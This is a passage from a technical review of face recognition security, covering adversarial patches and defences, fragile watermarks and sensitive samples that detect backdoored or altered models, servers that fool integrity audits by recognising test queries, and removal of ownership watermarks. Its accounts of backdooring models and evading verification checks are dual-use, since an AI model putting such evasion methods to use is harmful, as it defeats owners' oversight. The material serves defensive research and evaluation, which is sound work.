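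Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data, so that the network learns to give the right answer despite them. Developers look for network settings θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \;\; \underset{x}{\text{average}}\; \Big[\max_{p \,\in\, P} \;\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(A(x,p))\big)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the most damaging pattern from an allowed set *P*, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce the damage. The protection therefore depends on which patterns the developers allow and how thoroughly they search for the worst one. For example, training on faint changes to the whole picture does not expose the network to a bright patch on the forehead.

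Most of the evidence on adversarial training for face recognition concerns changes other than patches. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes the training as effective against small pixel changes. *StyleAT* (2026) extends it to semantic attacks, which alter a face's appearance in ways that are meaningful to people. Running the strongest version of those attacks during training could take too much computing time, so the method uses weaker, faster ones, although an attacker could still use the strongest. The method must also preserve accuracy on ordinary photos as a separate goal, because a network that learns to tolerate large changes may lose details that distinguish one person from another.

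Wu and colleagues did train on patches in earlier work, but according to *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020), their task included only ten people, all of whom appeared in the training data. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would protect a bank's customers, who are not in the training data.

The choice of model may also help. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted real faces with their best pattern, the two FaceNet models recognised the wearer in only 49 and 55 per cent of comparisons. The largest network of another type reached 95 per cent. Three models based on transformers, a newer network design, reached between 91 and 94 per cent, including TransFace, the model the team had used to compute the pattern. A better pattern might still defeat these models, but a stronger model also makes fewer ordinary errors, whereas adversarial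 training may cause more.

### Finding or removing the pattern

Another approach leaves the recognition model unchanged and adds software that looks for a suspicious region, then rejects the picture or covers the region. Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, propose a detector of this kind. They report good results even on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In this case, the attacks targeted the recognition model and the detector together.

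To adapt, an attacker adds the detector to the optimisation. If *D(p)* is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker minimises

$$\text{recognition objective}(p) + \mu\, D(p)$$

where μ sets the importance of staying unnoticed. The search then favours patterns that fool both parts. Such a pattern may be weaker against the recognition model than one computed without the detector, so even an imperfect detector can make an attack less effective.

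The broadest comparison of adaptive attacks on patch defences comes from object detectors, which find cars or people in a picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. Defences that used large, complex models or random steps held up better, partly because they made it harder for the attacker to calculate how to change the pattern, but an attacker who has more computing power or tries many variations may still find one that works. The same ranking of defences may not hold for faces.

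*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) uses patches built from pieces of natural images to attack image classification and face verification systems. It reports weaknesses in existing patch defences and gives the patches' natural appearance as one possible reason. For face verification, the patches contain parts of faces, so software that searches for unusual colours or textures may have little to find.

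Covering a suspicious region can also cause the system to reject genuine users. If the software mistakes patterned glasses or a plaster for an attack and masks them, the recognition model has less of the face to compare. A test of such a defence should therefore report the false non-match rate (FNMR) for people who wear glasses, make-up or bandages, as well as the share of attacks the defence stops.

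### Guarantees against small patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no pattern within stated limits can change the result. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, because it covers every pattern within those limits, not just the ones that have been tested.

Masking gives the simplest proof that a system can resist any patch up to a certain size. Suppose the system makes 36 copies of each login picture and covers a different part of the face in each, choosing the masks so that any such patch lies completely under at least one of them. It accepts the customer only if all 36 copies match the reference. Whatever is printed on an impersonator's patch, at least one copy hides it completely, so the attacker's own face would have to match the victim's in that copy.

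Genuine customers would be rejected more often, because they must match in every copy, including those with the eyes covered. If each of the 36 copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, about 30 per cent of genuine logins would fail (1 − 0.99³⁶). In practice the failures would tend to coincide, so the share would be lower, but still higher than with a single comparison.

To stop evasion, the rule has to be reversed so that a watchlist system raises an alarm if any of the 36 copies matches. At least one copy hides the evader's patch, but this guarantees a match only if the uncovered part of the face is enough to identify the person. Each search also has 36 chances of a false match, so a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 per copy could rise to as much as 1 in 280 per search.

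These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a tested product. Published masking defences such as PatchCleanser use more refined rules and were designed for image classifiers. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* notes that certified patch defences for classification still lose accuracy on ordinary pictures.

A proof of robustness holds only within its stated limits. A guarantee against small patches does not cover paint across the whole face or a patterned mask over its lower half. Glasses are difficult to defend against because masking them out of the picture also hides the eyes. The certified face recognition model tested in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* was built to resist perturbations of the picture rather than patches, and certificates of this kind typically cover only small perturbations. A buyer who is offered a "certifiably robust" model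 should ask which changes the certificate covers and how large they may be.

### Whether spoof detection catches these patterns

Because the wearer's face is live, presentation attack detection (PAD) may miss an adversarial pattern. In the 2023 experiment with solid patterns, volunteers wore 3D-printed pieces over the eyes and nose to impersonate other people. The researchers sent pictures of 50 attacker-victim pairs to four commercial spoof-detection services. Each accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50, an attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) of 82 to 96 per cent.

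The attack did less well against complete devices, which check for spoofing as well as comparing the face. The devices were two phones and two automated surveillance systems with several sensors. The attack succeeded in 23 of 50 cases on one device, and in six, seven and three of ten cases on the other three. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* argues that depth and infrared sensors easily expose flat fakes, while solid pieces register more like a real face. The experiments above include no comparable test of the forehead patch, the phone screen or the face paint against such sensors.

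Adversarial patterns fit the ISO definition of a presentation attack, and *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists adversarial glasses and patterns projected onto the face among presentation attack instruments. But the examples NIST, iBeta and the FIDO Alliance have published are photos, screens, videos and masks. NIST has not disclosed six of its nine attack types, so outsiders cannot rule out that one of them was an adversarial pattern.

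Standard tests may not cover these patterns well, because a laboratory can try the same printed photo on every product but has to compute an adversarial pattern for a particular recognition model or hope that an existing one transfers. If it tests the spoof detector alone, as NIST did, there is no recognition model to fool, and the test can show only whether the detector flags the glasses or the paint. Only a test of the complete system can show whether an attacker would get in. Buyers should therefore check whether the laboratory's report specifically mentions adversarial patterns.

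Stricter spoof detection would not be a simple remedy either, because many genuine customers wear glasses or make-up, and a detector that treated every unusual accessory as an attack would raise the BPCER. Wei and colleagues suggest that systems that judge spoofing, picture quality and identity together might help, but they describe such designs as largely unexplored.

### What a sound test needs

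A sound test needs an attacker who knows the defence, several recognition models, real cameras and both goals. The next table compares the physical experiments in this section with those four requirements.

| Experiment | Attacker knows the defence | Models or systems in the physical test | Real camera | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed glasses, 2016 | No defence tested | 2 research models | Yes | Both |
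| Solid pieces, 2023 | No | 3 recognition services, 4 devices | Yes | Impersonation |
| Forehead patch, 2025 | No defence tested | 2 research models | Yes | Evasion |
| Phone screen, 2026 | No defence tested | 1 commercial camera with a success rate | Yes | Evasion |
| Face paint, 2026 | No defence tested | 10 research models | Yes | Evasion |

None of the five experiments meets all four criteria. The largest gap is in testing defences. Four of the experiments measure how vulnerable an unprotected recognition model is, and none shows what an informed attacker could do to a protected one.

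An attack may also fail because it was poorly computed, so testers need to check its quality. A pattern computed on a model should work at least as well against that model as a pattern computed on another. In the digital stage of the face paint experiment, one model still recognised 51 per cent of faces under the best chevron pattern computed on that model, but only 42 per cent under one computed on TransFace. The search on the first model had evidently missed a stronger pattern. A developer who relied on the 51 per cent figure would have overestimated the model's resistance.

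Testers should also compare optimised patterns with unoptimised ones, such as a plain rectangle or random paint. Otherwise they may attribute to the optimisation an effect that comes from covering part of the face. They should state the threshold and the false match rate (FMR) it produces, report the number of people as well as the number of pictures, and publish the results for each pair of attacker and target in an impersonation test. An average of the six attempts with printed glasses would have hidden that some targets were easy to impersonate and others nearly impossible.

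Physical tests are hard to repeat, because light, pose and the fit of an accessory change every time. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) proposes using simulated 3D faces to test every pattern under the same conditions. In Borsukiewicz and colleagues' tests, the pattern that worked best on generated pictures also worked best on real faces, but its success rate fell from 74 to 20 per cent. These results suggest that simulation can help testers choose which patterns to print or paint, but that they still need to measure the success rate on real people in front of a camera.

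## Fragile watermarks that reveal a changed model

An adversarial pattern works on an unaltered recognition model, but an attacker who can reach the stored model can change it after its owner has tested and approved it. Fragile watermarks are meant to reveal such a change. If the owner can open the model file, a hash or a digital signature does this better than any watermark. If the model runs on someone else's server, the owner can send it secret test pictures for which its answers are likely to change if the model is altered. In one experiment on a face model, three such pictures were enough to expose a backdoor. But a dishonest server can learn to recognise test pictures. Researchers compared five methods of testing with such pictures in 2026, and when the server knows the method, all five need far more queries to detect a change than ordinary pictures would.

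### Changes that ordinary tests miss

A network's answers depend on its weights, the millions of numbers it learns during training. In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) consider a customer who uploads a finished model to a cloud provider. An attacker could alter the weights during the upload or in the provider's storage. The provider could also save money by swapping the model for a compressed version, made by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) or setting the smallest weights to zero (pruning).

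These changes can be hard to notice. He and colleagues cite a compression method that made a common image network 49 times smaller and reduced its accuracy by only 0.33 per cent. In *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted backdoors into three image classifiers and tested them on ordinary pictures. The backdoors changed the labels of between 0 and 3.2 per cent of the pictures, so a spot check with ten pictures would probably have found nothing.

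### A mark written into the weights

White-box methods hide a mark in the model's weights. Changing the last few digits of a weight such as 0.4382917 hardly affects the model's answers. The owner can divide the weights into blocks, use a secret key to compute a short check value from the leading digits in each block, and write that value into the trailing digits. To inspect the model later, the owner computes the check values again and compares them with the hidden ones. A mismatch shows which block somebody has altered. If each check value has 16 bits, a random change to a block has a 1 in 65,536 chance of going unnoticed.

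*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) describes several variations. A method from 2020 hides a hash of the model in the parts of the network that affect accuracy least, and lets the owner remove the mark without a trace. One from 2021 can locate altered blocks but does not detect every change. A 2024 method hides 20 bits in each 32-bit weight, enough to store the information needed to repair damaged weights. However, writing a mark changes the model slightly, and in a deep network these changes can grow from layer to layer.

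### How sensitive samples work

He and colleagues introduced the best-known black-box method, sensitive samples, and presented it at a computer vision conference in 2019. The owner creates the samples before handing over the model, while the weights are still available. If *f* is the model, *W* its weights and *x* an input, then a small change Δ*w* to the weights changes the output roughly as follows:

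$$f(W+\Delta w,\,x) \;\approx\; f(W,x) + \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\,\Delta w$$

The owner can't know in advance which change an attacker will make, but can look for inputs with a large gradient, meaning that the output reacts strongly to any small change in the weights:

$$\max_x \;\left\|\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|^2 \quad \text{while } x \text{ stays close to an ordinary picture}$$

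In an invented example, a face classifier chooses between Anna and Ben, and an attacker raises one weight by 0.001. For an ordinary photo, the model gives Anna a probability of 0.95, and the gradient of that probability with respect to the weight is −2, so the probability falls to 0.948 and the answer is still Anna. For a sensitive sample, Anna's probability starts at 0.52 and the gradient is −50, so the probability falls to 0.47 and the answer becomes Ben.

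The sample in this example reacts so easily because its gradient is steep and its two probabilities are almost tied. The method of He and colleagues looks only for a steep gradient. It starts with an ordinary picture and adjusts the pixels step by step, stopping before the picture looks unusual. Many later methods look for near-ties between classes, and some also look for a steep gradient.

One sample cannot reveal changes to all the weights. If a neuron's output is zero for a picture, a small change to the weights that carry this output onwards does not affect the answer. He and colleagues therefore generate 100 candidate samples, choose the one that activates the most neurons, and then keep adding the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In their face model, ten samples covered 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons they wanted to protect.

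The owner secretly stores the chosen samples and the model's answers to them. To check the deployed model, the owner sends it the samples and compares the new answers with the stored ones. A single different answer shows that the model has changed.

He and colleagues report no false alarms, since an unaltered model gives the same answer to the same picture every time. However, a server with different hardware may round numbers differently or compress the picture before processing it, and either could change the answer for a sample whose top scores are nearly equal. The method also can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate update, so the owner has to make new samples after every update.

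### How many samples are enough

Suppose that each sample reveals a certain change with probability 0.8, and that the samples are independent. The change goes unnoticed only if every sample misses it. For five samples, the probability of that is

$$(1-0.8)^5 = 0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 1 in 3,000. Real samples are not independent, because they all test the same altered model. The next table compares the detection rate that two independent samples would have with the rate that researchers measured. The two compression experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

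| Experiment | One sample | Two, if independent | Two, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: backdoor, face model | 94.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| He and colleagues: compression, CIFAR-10 | 50.3% | 75.3% | 84.7% |
| Gao, Tang and colleagues: compression, CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 65.6% | 44.7% |

The samples from He and colleagues did better than independent ones would have, presumably because the researchers chose samples that cover different neurons. In the last row, the second sample added almost nothing. Gao, Tang and colleagues create their samples in pairs that lie close together on either side of a boundary between two classes, so neither sample is likely to detect a change that leaves this part of the boundary in place.

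The risk of missing a change is greatest when some changes escape every sample. Suppose that 5 per cent of possible changes affect only weights that no sample can test, and that each sample detects the remaining changes with probability 0.842. The average detection rate per sample is still 0.8, but five samples now miss a change about 5 per cent of the time, over 150 times as often as in the first calculation. Adding more samples of the same kind would not help, because they could not test those weights either.

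### Detection rates from 2018 to 2026

Later researchers tried to make samples more sensitive, or to create them without access to the model's weights. In *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022) trained a second network to generate test pictures, using only the protected model's outputs. In *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) adjusted ordinary training pictures until the model assigned roughly equal probabilities to all the classes.

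The table gives typical results. Some are detection rates, meaning how often the test as a whole detected the change. Others are the share of samples for which the model's answer changed. If the model's answer changes for 75 out of 100 samples, the test has clearly detected the change, so a share of 75 per cent is no worse than a detection rate of 99 per cent.

| Work | Model's task | Change | Test inputs | Result |
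|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Faces | Backdoor | 3 | 100% detected |
| He and colleagues | Traffic signs | Retraining on poisoned data | 2 | 99.97% detected |
| He and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Compression from 32 to 8 bits | 10 | 99.96% detected |
| Yin, Yin and Zhang | CIFAR-10 | Retraining of the last layer | 100 | 44–74% changed answer |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Light retraining | 100 | 75–80% changed answer |
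| Gao, Tang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 1 pair | 99.6% detected |

None of these methods reduces the model's accuracy, because they do not change its weights. An earlier method retrained the model to embed test pictures in it, which lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 90.3 per cent in Yin, Yin and Zhang's comparison.

How well a method detects one kind of change is a poor guide to how well it detects another. Gao, Tang and colleagues' pairs of samples detected backdoors at least 92 per cent of the time in each of their three classifiers, while random pairs from two older methods detected them 48 to 86 per cent of the time. After compression to 8 bits, however, the new pairs detected the change only 45 to 79 per cent of the time, and random pairs from both older methods did better on all three classifiers.

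In most of these experiments, inventors tested their own methods. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) instead compared five methods by other researchers on 270 altered image classifiers in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*. They had to rebuild two, including SDBF, a 2025 method that looks for inputs where several classes are nearly tied and small changes have a large effect. The next table shows how often the label of a single test picture changed.

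| Kind of change | Ordinary pictures | Sensitive samples (2019) | SDBF (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light retraining of the last layer | 0.2% | 0.01% | 21% |
| Redirecting one chosen picture | 0.9% | 19% | 19% |
| Backdoor | 6% | 31% | 79% |
| Up to five flipped bits | 2% | 0.03% | 48% |
| Quantisation | 21% | 19% | 66% |
| Pruning | 12% | 10% | 62% |
| Average | 7% | 13% | 49% |

Sensitive samples detected backdoors about five times as often as ordinary pictures did, but were less sensitive than ordinary pictures to four of the six kinds of change. Their detection rate for backdoors was also far below the 94 per cent that He and colleagues measured with one sample. Differences in the models and backdoors may explain part of the gap. He and colleagues appear to have tested only one backdoored face model, repeating the test with different samples, so their figure may not hold for other backdoors.

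Assuming average rates and independence between samples, an owner would need five SDBF samples, 22 sensitive samples or 41 ordinary pictures for a 95 per cent chance of at least one changed label. If only the last layer were lightly retrained, the owner would need 13, about 30,000 or about 1,250, respectively. An owner who used the average rate to choose the number of samples would therefore have almost no protection against that change with the 2019 method.

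### From identity labels to face embeddings

Only He and colleagues tested models on faces. Their main face model, VGG-Face, matched each picture to one of a fixed list of people. They also changed random weights in a very small model that recognised 40 people, and detected more than 95 per cent of the changes when each affected 1 per cent of the weights. The other experiments used objects, animals, traffic signs, flowers or handwritten digits. None of the experiments tested a model that returns embeddings, as a bank's face recognition system does.

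The search for a steep gradient would also work on embeddings, because it works for any list of output numbers. An owner could store the embedding of each secret picture and later measure how far the new embedding has moved. This might work better than comparing labels, because an embedding contains more information about the model. One sample detected the backdoor in VGG-Face 94.1 per cent of the time when the model returned only its top answer, and 100 per cent of the time when it returned its five most likely names. The owner would need a threshold to allow for small rounding differences, and this brings a risk of false alarms.

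Methods that look for near-ties between classes would need more adaptation, since an embedding model has no classes. If the service returns only "match" or "no match", the owner could look for pairs of pictures whose similarity is very close to the match threshold τ:

$$\max_{x_1,\,x_2}\;\left\|\frac{\partial \cos\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)}{\partial W}\right\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \cos\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\approx\tau$$

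A pair might score 0.602, just above the threshold of 0.6 from the bank example. If a change to the model lowers the score by 0.005, the answer switches from match to no match. The owner would need some pairs just above the threshold and others just below it, because a change could move the scores in either direction. Adjusting the threshold would also set off the alarm.

To use such a pair with a real login system, the owner would have to enrol the first picture in a test account and submit the second as a login attempt, which good injection detection should block. The owner would therefore need a separate way to send test pictures to the recognition model, but a dishonest provider could then easily treat those requests differently. The software that aligns and crops each face might also remove the fine adjustments that make a sample sensitive.

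*Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) provides the closest evidence. It tests a fragile watermark against three kinds of modification to seven models that transform or generate images. A secret trigger image makes the model produce a hidden mark, which should break if the model changes. The experiments show that a black-box check can work without class labels, but they don't cover face embeddings.

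### Why a hash is better when the file is available

A hash, signed or not, would have revealed every change in the experiments above. It also does not affect the model's accuracy or require assumptions about what the attacker will change.

A serious objection to white-box marks is that anyone who can read the mark also has the weights and could compute a hash instead. An owner who wants to know which part of the model changed can store a separate hash for each block, and can repair the damage from a backup copy. A hidden mark can't get lost in transit because it is inside the file, but a signature can be sent with the file just as well. Gao, Cheng and Yin point out in their survey that a hash of the whole file also changes after harmless edits, such as a changed comment. The owner can avoid this by hashing only the parts that affect the model's answers.

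*ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in a model's computational graph, which specifies the operations the network performs and their order. These backdoors leave the weights unchanged, so a hash of the weights alone would not detect them. *ShadowLogic* recommends that organisations hash or sign the whole graph as well. It also proposes a public registry of hashes for verified models, so that users could regularly compare their copies with the original. For face recognition, the signature should also cover the face alignment software and the match threshold, since changing either can let the wrong person in.

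### When the model runs on someone else's server

A customer of a remote service could ask the provider for the model's hash, but He and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can send the correct hash while running a different model. Even if the customer downloads the model and finds it intact, the provider may be answering users with a different copy. Test queries avoid this problem in principle, because the customer checks the answers that the service actually gives.

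Another solution uses processors with a secure enclave, a protected area that can issue a signed statement about the software running inside it. If the statement also covered the hash of the loaded model, the customer could verify a remote model almost as reliably as a local file. This works only if the provider offers such hardware and the customer trusts its manufacturer.

A bank that licenses a face model often can't see its weights, so it would have to ask the vendor for sensitive samples. *Michscan* (2025) identifies this as a gap in existing black-box checks and tests a running network by measuring the device's power use. This method would suit a device on the bank's premises better than a distant data centre. Methods that need only the model's answers, such as Yin, Yin and Zhang's, would let the bank create its own test pictures. It would have to create them from a copy or service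 that it already trusts, because the test, like a signature, can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start.

Customers of language models face the same problem. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare a remote model's answers with those of a genuine copy on the customer's own computer. They report that their test detected compressed, retrained and substituted models better than earlier tests with the same limited number of queries. They designed the queries not to stand out, so that a dishonest provider could not treat them differently. They did not test face recognition.

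### Servers that recognise the test queries

A dishonest server can look for queries that differ from ordinary traffic, answer them with a stored copy of the original model, and use the altered model for all other queries. Hoque and colleagues found that when the server knew which of the five methods the owner used, it recognised between 96 and 100 per cent of the test pictures and wrongly flagged at most 5 per cent of ordinary ones.

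This removes most of the protection the samples offered. If the server recognises 98 per cent of test queries, each of the five samples that had a 0.8 probability of detecting a change now has a probability of only 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. The chance that at least one of the five detects the change falls from 99.97 to about 8 per cent.

The next table shows how many queries an owner would need for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least ten changed labels, once the server filters out the queries it recognises.

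| Test pictures | Share the server recognises | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples (2019) | 99.8% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck (2023) | 98.1% | 4,082 |
| IBSF (2024) | 99.9% | 96,400 |
| MiSentry (2024) | 96.1% | 2,589 |
| SDBF (2025) | 100% | at least 708,000 |
| Ordinary pictures | 1.2% (wrongly flagged) | 221 |

Hoque and colleagues also prove that part of the problem is unavoidable. Let Δ be the difference between how often test pictures and ordinary pictures change their label when somebody alters the model. The best possible detector then has a balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on test pictures and on ordinary ones, of at least

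$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2}$$

The labels of SDBF pictures changed 49 per cent of the time and those of ordinary pictures 7 per cent, so Δ is 0.42 and the best detector must reach at least 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The more sensitive the test pictures are, the easier they are to recognise. The detectors tested did much better than this minimum, probably because creating the pictures leaves other traces in them. The server recognised nearly all of the sensitive samples, even though they were the least sensitive of the five types.

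A server that does not know the owner's method has more difficulty recognising the owner's pictures. Hoque and colleagues left out each of the five methods in turn, trained their detector on the other four, and tested it on the one left out. It recognised 54 per cent of PublicCheck's pictures, 66 per cent of MiSentry's, and at least 98 per cent for each of the other three. In the case least favourable to the server, PublicCheck needed only 66 queries, compared with 221 for ordinary pictures. Keeping the method secret can therefore help, though an owner can't easily tell whether the provider has guessed it.

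Hoque and colleagues designed test pictures to be harder for the server to recognise. The server's success rate fell to 60 per cent, but the new pictures changed label only 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for ordinary pictures. An owner who distrusts the provider might therefore do just as well with a large number of ordinary pictures, which need no preparation. Even then, the test would reveal little about the subtlest changes, such as light retraining of the last layer.

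The filtering attack works only for someone who controls how the server handles queries. An outsider who replaces a model file in the provider's storage usually can't do this, so the customer's test queries would reach the altered model. A provider that compresses a model to save storage would have to keep the original as well to answer the test queries, and would lose much of the space it saved.

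## Ownership watermarks in stolen models

A robust watermark, unlike a fragile one, is meant to survive changes, so that a developer can recognise a stolen model even after the thief has retrained or compressed it. For the same reason, it can't show that a model is unaltered. A bank that finds the vendor's mark in its face model learns where the model came from, but somebody may have added a backdoor since. Designers usually report that their marks survive the attacks they tried, but when Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) attacked eleven designs in *SoK*, none withstood every attack. Newer designs do better in their inventors' own tests, few of which involve faces. Many of the marks that an owner can check over the internet are technically backdoors themselves.

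### A bit string in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of 256 bits in one layer of an image classifier. They averaged the layer's filters, which are small blocks of weights, into a single list *w*. The secret key is a table *X* of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies row *j* by the weights and checks the sign of the sum:

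$$b_j = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \sum_i X_{ji}\,w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } b_j = 0$$

With the invented weights (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), a key row of (1, 2, −1) gives −0.4, so the bit is 0. A row of (−1, 1, 2) gives 0.5, so the bit is 1.

During training, an extra penalty adjusts the weights until every row gives the bit the owner chose. This barely affects accuracy, because many different sets of weights classify pictures about equally well. On CIFAR-10, the marked model had an error rate of 7.97 per cent and an unmarked one 8.04 per cent. Writing the string into a finished model without retraining it had raised the error rate to 10.57 per cent by the time all 256 bits were correct.

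The string survived fine-tuning (further training on new or old data) with no wrong bits. It also stayed intact when Uchida and colleagues set 65 per cent of the layer's weights to zero, and had only two wrong bits at 80 per cent. But the owner needs the weights to read the string, and a thief who runs the stolen model on a private server will not provide them.

### Trigger pictures with chosen answers

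Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, designed a watermark that the owner can check by sending pictures to the suspect service. They gave each of 100 abstract pictures a randomly chosen label, such as "automobile", and trained a classifier on these trigger pictures together with the ordinary data.

The marked models gave the chosen answer for all 100 triggers. Unmarked models did so for 7 per cent of the triggers on CIFAR-10, 1 per cent on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and none on ImageNet (1,000 classes). Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than half a percentage point. The mark lasted better when Adi and colleagues trained the model with the triggers from the start than when they added them to a finished model.

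### The ownership test as a calculation

An unrelated model will match some of the chosen answers by luck, so the owner has to show that the number of matches is too high for luck. If each of *n* triggers has an independent probability *p* of matching by chance, the probability of at least *k* matches is

$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

The table applies this to 100 triggers and a model with ten classes, where *p* is 0.1.

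| Matches out of 100 | Probability for an unrelated model |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 55% |
| 16 or more | 4% |
| 20 or more | 1 in 500 |
| 25 or more | 1 in 76,000 |

The owner doesn't need a suspect model to match every trigger. When Adi and colleagues retrained a marked CIFAR-10 model for a different dataset, it still matched 72 of the 100 triggers, far more than would match by chance.

Lukas and colleagues set their thresholds so that 5 per cent of unrelated models would exceed them. That rate is reasonable for comparing methods but far too high for accusing anyone of theft. A vendor who tested 1,000 unrelated services would wrongly accuse about 50 of them.

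The formula also fails if the triggers resemble each other. One of the eleven designs adds the same noise pattern to every trigger and gives them all the same label. An unrelated model may well put all these pictures into one class, which will sometimes be the owner's. Using 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models, Lukas and colleagues estimated that one unrelated model in 20 would reach a match rate of about 49 per cent on these triggers. Under the formula, the probability of 49 matches in 100 would be less than one in a billion billion. For the randomly labelled triggers of Adi and colleagues, the corresponding estimate was 15 per cent, close to what the formula predicts.

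### The same test for a face model

A deployed face model returns an embedding, so a watermark test has no labels to count. Adi and colleagues had a similar problem when they retrained a model for new classes, and solved it by saving the original last layer and reattaching it for the test. The owner of a face model could also save the last layer from training and apply it to the embeddings that a suspect service returns. However, a thief could apply the same rotation to every embedding. The angles between embeddings would not change, so recognition would still work, but the owner's layer would give meaningless answers. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) proposes an ownership test meant to survive such changes.

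Comparing the service's embeddings with each other avoids the problem, since rotation doesn't change their cosine similarity. *ArmSSL* (2026) does this with secret pairs of pictures and a statistical test. *AWEncoder* (2022) trains the model to give secretly altered pictures embeddings close to that of one key picture. *SSL-WM* (2022) makes the embeddings of marked pictures so alike that a classifier built on the stolen model gives nearly all those pictures the same label.

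Knowing how an innocent model would behave is difficult. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) tested a mark of this kind, placed in the training data, by checking whether pictures with the trigger had unusually similar embeddings. The test correctly flagged the model trained on the marked data, but it also flagged three innocent models, for which the calculated probability of a chance result ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10⁴⁹. Any good model, stolen or not, probably produces similar embeddings for pictures that share a pattern.

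Random choices can remove this bias. Suppose the owner takes a secret picture and two possible partners, tosses a coin to choose one, and trains the model to place that partner closer to the secret picture. An unrelated model will match the coin toss half the time, however similar the pictures are. If a suspect model matches in 33 of 40 such sets, the formula with *p* = 0.5 gives a probability of about 1 in 47,000. This example only illustrates the arithmetic. The method is untested, and the trained similarities might not be strong enough to survive an attack.

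A service that answers only "match" or "no match" gives the owner less information, but the owner could plant pairs of different-looking pictures that the stolen model should match. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, an unrelated model would match three or more of 100 such pairs about once in 6 million tests. This holds only if the secret pictures behave like ordinary faces, so the owner would need to check that on several unrelated models.

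### Eleven designs under attack

Lukas and colleagues tested the two designs described above and nine others on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Their attacks altered each picture before the model received it, modified the stolen model, or trained a new model on the old one's answers. The attacker knew which design the owner had used, but not the secret key. An attack succeeded if it pushed the mark below the detection threshold and lowered accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

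Every watermark design failed against at least one attack. Removing the watermark lowered the stolen model's accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and by at most three on ImageNet. No single attack removed every watermark, but combinations of attacks did. Altering the input images often failed, while training a new model on the stolen model's outputs defeated nearly all the designs.

Uchida and colleagues' watermark withstood every known way of modifying the model. Only an attack that Lukas and colleagues had designed against it removed it. Attackers could remove Adi and colleagues' watermark from a CIFAR-10 model in negligible time. Both watermarks had passed their inventors' tests. Passing tests in which the inventor chooses the attacks is therefore weak evidence that a watermark is hard to remove.

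The most effective attack started from a network already trained for another task. On ImageNet, it took about a quarter of the 100 hours needed to train a model from scratch, but it required at least 500,000 pictures. Lukas and colleagues gave attackers who copied a model all of its training images, without the labels. Few real thieves would have those images, but this matters less for face recognition because large public datasets of faces exist.

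### Fine-tuning and pruning in newer tests

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) describes a successor to the bit string, designed to resist forgery and overwriting. The watermark stayed fully detectable in every fine-tuning test, but the tests allowed the attacker at most 100 passes through the training data.

*ArmSSL* is more relevant to face recognition because it watermarks models that return embeddings. Removing up to 40 per cent of the weights hardly changed the result of its ownership test. Removing 99 per cent reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on the model to between 10 and 25 per cent, so the stolen model would be of little use.

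Pruning is a greater threat to a watermark when the thief can guess which neurons carry it. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) explains that switching off those neurons can greatly weaken a trigger-based mark without much loss of accuracy. Tests that remove only the smallest weights are therefore weak evidence that a mark would survive a thief who knows the design. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) argues more broadly that most trigger-based designs have little theoretical guarantee behind their claimed resistance to removal.

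### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, a thief without the model file sends many pictures to the service and trains a new model to give the same answers. The new model has its own weights, so it lacks any bit string embedded in the original weights. Ordinary triggers tend to disappear too, because the thief's pictures don't include them and the new model never learns the answers the owner chose for them.

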